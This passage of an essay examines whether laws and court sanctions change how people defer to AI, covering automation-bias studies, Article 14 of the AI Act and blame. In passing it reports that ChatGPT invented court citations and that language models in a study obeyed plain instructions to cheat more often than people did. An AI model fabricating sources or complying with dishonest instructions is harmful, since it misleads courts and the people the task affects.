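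If the EU does replace the ban with a permission, the law's message might change more than companies' practice, since the exceptions already let them automate many decisions. The end of compulsory voting in Swiss cantons suggests that withdrawing a law's message can matter. But Swiss voters knew they had a duty to vote, whereas fewer than half of Europeans say they know what the GDPR is.

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to regulating deference. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that sell high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For some systems that identify people by their faces or bodies, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts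 on it.

These duties don't bind anyone yet, because on July 24, 2026, nine days before most of them would have begun, the EU published a regulation that postponed them (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Nobody can yet measure how Article 14 affects norms, but researchers have a year to survey the people it will cover before it takes effect.

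American courts have used existing law to punish unchecked deference to AI. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for vouching for citations they had not checked and then standing by them when the court asked questions. Courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other cases, so the fines have not ended the practice. It is unclear whether they made lawyers more careful, because far more lawyers now use AI and nobody has counted how many check its work.

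### Does the required reviewer really review?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, which is to notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes. He argued that the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the employee at the end of the process. Green proposed that agencies should first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then let the public review their case.

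An experiment with radiologists supports Green's first point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists act as the kind of human reviewer the rules call for, reading mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

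Knowing about automation bias doesn't seem to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received some deliberately faulty AI advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors. They were free to ignore the advice, as overseers will be under Article 14. The study is small, and its written cases didn't include the follow-up tests and colleagues that catch mistakes in a hospital.

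Article 14 relies heavily on making people aware of automation bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts this duty mainly on the companies that provide AI systems, and so neglects how system design and working conditions cause over-reliance. A benefits officer with four minutes per file will approve most recommendations, even after training on automation bias.

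How often reviewers approve the AI's recommendations is the easiest figure for regulators to collect, but it could mislead them. Suppose one system makes 2 errors in 100 decisions and its reviewer catches both, while another makes 20 errors and its reviewer catches 2. Both reviewers approve 98 decisions, but the second lets 18 errors through.

To tell them apart, an inspector would have to plant known errors among the cases, as the mammography researchers did, and count how many the reviewer finds. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between simple checklists and costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice also matters for norms, because under a checklist an organization can comply by giving someone the title of reviewer, and employees may learn that signing off is a formality. Roy's warning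 about unenforced laws applies here too.

### Could safety rules make people trust AI more?

A law that makes AI safer might also make people less careful with it. Someone who believes officials have checked a system has less reason to check its answers. This becomes a problem if trust grows faster than safety. In the invented figures below, people who check an AI's answers catch half of its errors, and people who don't check catch none.

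| | AI errors per 100 answers | People who accept without checking | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 15 | 40% | 10.5 |
| After the law, same habits | 10 | 40% | 7.0 |
| After the law, more trust | 10 | 70% | 8.5 |
| Weaker law, more trust | 13 | 70% | 11.1 |

In the third row, the law prevents 2 errors instead of 3.5 because people trust the AI more. In the last row, people are worse off than before the law, because it improved the AI only slightly but raised their trust just as much.

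The evidence is mixed on the first step in this argument, that rules raise trust. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, describes two survey experiments in Belgium. They also published this work with a colleague in 2023. Participants read about three imaginary government projects that would use AI to spot potholes, flag suspicious tax returns and track crowds through their phones. Everyone also read that experts had doubts about privacy.

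In the first experiment, some participants learned that the government had hired independent data lawyers and would set legal limits on its use of AI. Some also read about ethical rules, such as a duty to make every decision explainable. In the second, some learned that trained civil servants would evaluate the AI's results before any final decision. None of this information changed participants' trust much. Their existing opinions, especially their worries about privacy and discrimination, predicted their answers far better.

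The team's interviews suggest why. Campaign groups remembered past failures and judged everything the government did with AI by them, rather than assessing each project separately. One participant recalled losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date between them and their mother, and a description of legal safeguards is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that. The experiments can't rule out an effect of real laws, since participants read a promise from a government they already had opinions about.

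Labels on products have done better, at least in some studies. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which some participants saw an AI system with a certification label. The label raised trust and the intention to use the system, especially when it listed the principles behind it. People who had seen a labeled system also trusted unlabeled ones less. The first experiment had 128 participants, mostly young adults in Germany recruited through social media. People may also intend to use a system without believing its answers.

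Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which AI labels increased trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they didn't. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a possible reason, a tipping point at which people trust a system enough that a label adds nothing, though it still helps a system they doubt. If so, safety laws will do little to increase deference to popular chatbots, whose users already trust them, but will do more for unfamiliar systems. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) found that the standards a company followed mattered less than its openness and its apparent concern for society.

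The clearest increase in deference came from explanations. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In an experiment with 717 people, any explanation made participants trust the system more and more likely to follow its recommendation. Lawmakers often require explanations so that people can challenge a machine's advice, but this result suggests that explanations can also persuade people to follow it, perhaps even when it is bad.

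Information can also help people choose better AI systems without increasing their reliance on AI. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and let them delegate each one to an AI from a pool of ten, some of which were poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy score, they avoided the poor ones far more often, but they didn't delegate more or less overall. A rule requiring companies to publish accuracy figures might therefore lead people to better systems without making them hand over more decisions.

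These experiments make it unlikely that a general law such as the AI Act will noticeably increase deference. People would first have to know about the law, and *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found in a 2023 survey of 1,506 Germans that the people who had heard of the EU's plans were mainly those who sought out information about AI. A label or explanation on the screen also reaches people who don't know about the law. If the EU's rules make people more trusting, the effect will probably come through these labels and explanations. This prediction applies well to unfamiliar systems but poorly to chatbots that people have used for years.

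### Who loses respect and who gets the blame

Evidence suggests that professionals who admit to using AI risk losing the trust of clients and colleagues. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Schilke and Reimann think this is because using AI made the person's work seem less legitimate. Researchers have found similar penalties in news, but mixed effects in advertising.

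People therefore judge professionals for using AI, and a law that requires disclosure would expose more of them to that judgment. Some might rely on AI less, while others might conceal their use, which would make it harder to ask a colleague to check the result. A law could also soften the judgment, because if every accountant has to disclose using AI, disclosure doesn't set any one of them apart.

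The threat of blame can push professionals toward deferring to AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who followed the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. A cautious doctor would conclude that following the AI is safer when it recommends standard care.

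People also blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). If the same holds for other shared decisions, a law that puts a human reviewer in charge also shifts blame onto that reviewer. That could make reviewers more careful, but Green worried that it mostly protects the people who bought the system, who are better placed than the reviewer to fix it.

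Liability strengthens whatever the profession already treats as good practice. Courts punish lawyers who defer without checking because checking citations was a duty long before AI. Doctors have no such simple rule. If hospitals start treating an AI's reading of a scan as part of standard care, the legal duty of care that now limits doctors' deference to AI could require it.

### Reserving a task for humans

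Some laws go further and forbid handing certain tasks to AI. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars companies from offering AI therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI to schedule appointments or draft notes, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions or produce a treatment plan that no professional has reviewed. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Nevada passed similar limits the same year.

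*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that helps a person, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more skeptical when it seems to replace human judgment. A law that forbids AI therapists therefore matches what many people already think, and could easily get credit for an attitude it didn't create.

Illinois's law seems likely to influence therapists far more than people looking for help. Therapists can lose their licenses, their clients can complain, and a professional body teaches them the rules. Someone who tells a general chatbot about panic attacks breaks no law, and the company can say that it isn't selling therapy. The nearest precedent is Ireland's smoking ban, which had no visible effect in private homes in its first year. Illinois may succeed in reserving the word "therapist" for humans while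 private use of chatbots continues much as before.

A stronger reason to restrict some kinds of delegation is that people behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies. In the basic task, participants rolled a die and were paid more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves.

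Other participants handed the reporting to a machine. About three-quarters of those who wrote explicit rules for it, such as "if the die shows 1, report 1", stayed honest, compared with 12% to 16% of those who only set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. People who would not have lied themselves or told a machine to lie were willing to ask for profit and let the machine decide how to make it.

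The researchers also had people and language models carry out written instructions. When told plainly to cheat, the language models obeyed far more often than the people did. General reminders about ethics helped only a little. A specific ban on cheating in that task, written into the user's request, worked best, but even that usually didn't stop every model.

Bénabou and Tirole's model of stigma helps explain why this might matter for norms. A vague goal such as "maximize profit" reveals little about the person who set it, so it carries little stigma, and that person can be sincerely surprised by the result. A law could restore some of the stigma by making whoever sets the goal responsible for how the machine meets it. This prediction rests on games with small sums that participants played alone. In a company, auditors and colleagues might deter people from setting such goals, or a manager's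 orders might make setting them easier.

In the Köbis experiments, most people stayed honest when they had to give the AI explicit rules, so lawmakers could reduce the harm from delegation by regulating it instead of banning it. That argument doesn't apply to therapy, where the objection is to what the client receives.

### Superintelligence and the argument over who decides

The most ambitious proposal would prevent one kind of delegation by banning the AI that people would delegate to. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial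 Intelligence. The article's main objection is that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

A bill that hasn't passed gives people little reason to change their estimate of public opinion, since any two legislators can introduce one. If Congress did pass it, its message would reach people who already agree with its direction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary proposals. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety, but that preference is compatible with many policies milder than a ban.

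A ban would probably be least persuasive to the people whose choices matter most here, those who readily defer to AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey of Americans, people who trusted AI companies and AI itself were less likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. These are presumably also the people most willing to let AI decide things for them. It would also be hard to separate the bill's effect on norms from its effect on which AI systems exist, because a successful ban would leave no superintelligence to hand decisions to.

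AI company leaders have argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported on November 25, 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

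Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors giving up human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

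No one in this exchange publicly defended handing over control of society to AI. That suggests an injunctive norm, at least about what an executive can respectably say, though rivals also have commercial reasons to claim the norm as their own. If the report about Anthropic's employees is right, private opinion inside the industry is more divided than the public statements. It is unclear where the norm begins to apply. Self-driving cars and systems that rank emergency patients make life-and-death choices, but they do not govern society. When people agree on a principle but disagree about its boundary, a law can work like McAdams's stop sign, by letting everyone know which boundary others will use. To do this, the law would have to list particular decisions, because a general ban on surrendering human control would leave courts to settle where the boundary lies.

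### Where law could change these norms

The professions are the most promising place for law to shape how people defer to AI. When a lawyer files an invented citation, the opposing side can easily find it, the duty to check is old, and a named person is punished in public. The experiments on legal limits suggest that people disapprove most when an offense looks deliberate and is easy to detect. Invented citations are easy to detect, but most of the lawyers who filed them were careless rather than dishonest. Punishing them will probably strengthen the norm that lawyers must check what an AI gives them, without creating a norm against using AI. The experiments tested students and members of the public, so we can only guess how lawyers judge each other.

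The effect of rules is harder to predict in medicine. Doctors also have licenses and duties, but colleagues can't tell from a signed report whether the doctor thought about the scan or accepted the software's reading. Rules would be more likely to work if they made scrutiny visible, for instance by having doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Hospitals could then compare the two and notice doctors who never disagreed with the AI.

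Public offices will probably change their procedures more than their employees' opinions. Citizens rarely learn how an office reached a decision, so they can't reward careful officials or complain about careless ones. There is also little reason to expect citizens to change their minds, since the GDPR taught Europeans about their rights without making them feel more in control of their data. A scandal might change opinions more than either law, if people generalize from failures as Kleizen and colleagues' interviews suggest.

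Law can barely reach the everyday advice people get from AI in private. No law tells people whether to follow a chatbot's suggestions about a quarrel, a rash or a job offer, and nobody would see whether they obeyed such a law. Labels and reminders can reach people in private, but in the British label experiment, telling people about an AI's nature didn't make its arguments less persuasive. Norms about professional use could still spread into private life, for example if someone who has to check AI output at work gets into the habit of checking it at home. If French homes after the smoking bans are a guide, this would take years and be hard to attribute to a law.

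### Convenience and rising ability

There is a strong argument that none of this will matter for long. As AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers find fewer errors per hour of checking, and one who has confirmed a thousand correct answers has good reason to skim the next. Employers pay for those hours, so competitors who skip the checks will have lower costs. Once few people check, those who still do look slow instead of careful, and Cooter's tipping point then works against the law.

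Erlei and colleagues found that people often don't delegate to a machine even when it is good enough, which contradicts an assumption in part of this argument. In one version of their experiment, participants had full information about every system, and the good ones were right 90% of the time. Participants still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to those systems, and earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. This reluctance may shrink with practice, but custom and taste can keep people from delegating for a while, even when it is convenient and no law discourages it.

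The more serious difficulty is that experience may undermine these laws, even though it won over Irish smokers and Charlotte's parents. If people use AI every day and it nearly always gives good answers, they will conclude that the oversight rules are a nuisance based on an unfounded fear. Serious errors will be too rare to change their minds, just as drivers ignored seat belts because most trips were safe. Seat belt laws overcame that problem because the police could see who was unbelted, but nobody can see whether a person is paying attention to an AI's answers.

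How well a rule survives should therefore depend on the reason behind it. A rule justified by AI's mistakes will weaken as AI improves and people see that it has. Better AI doesn't undermine rules based on the claim that someone must answer for a decision, or that the people it affects should have a say. Courts don't let lawyers blame an assistant for a false citation, however good the assistant is, and voters would not give up elections because a machine could choose a better government. Legislators who want a norm of human involvement to last have reason to state that kind of purpose in the law, and to require a human only where that purpose applies.
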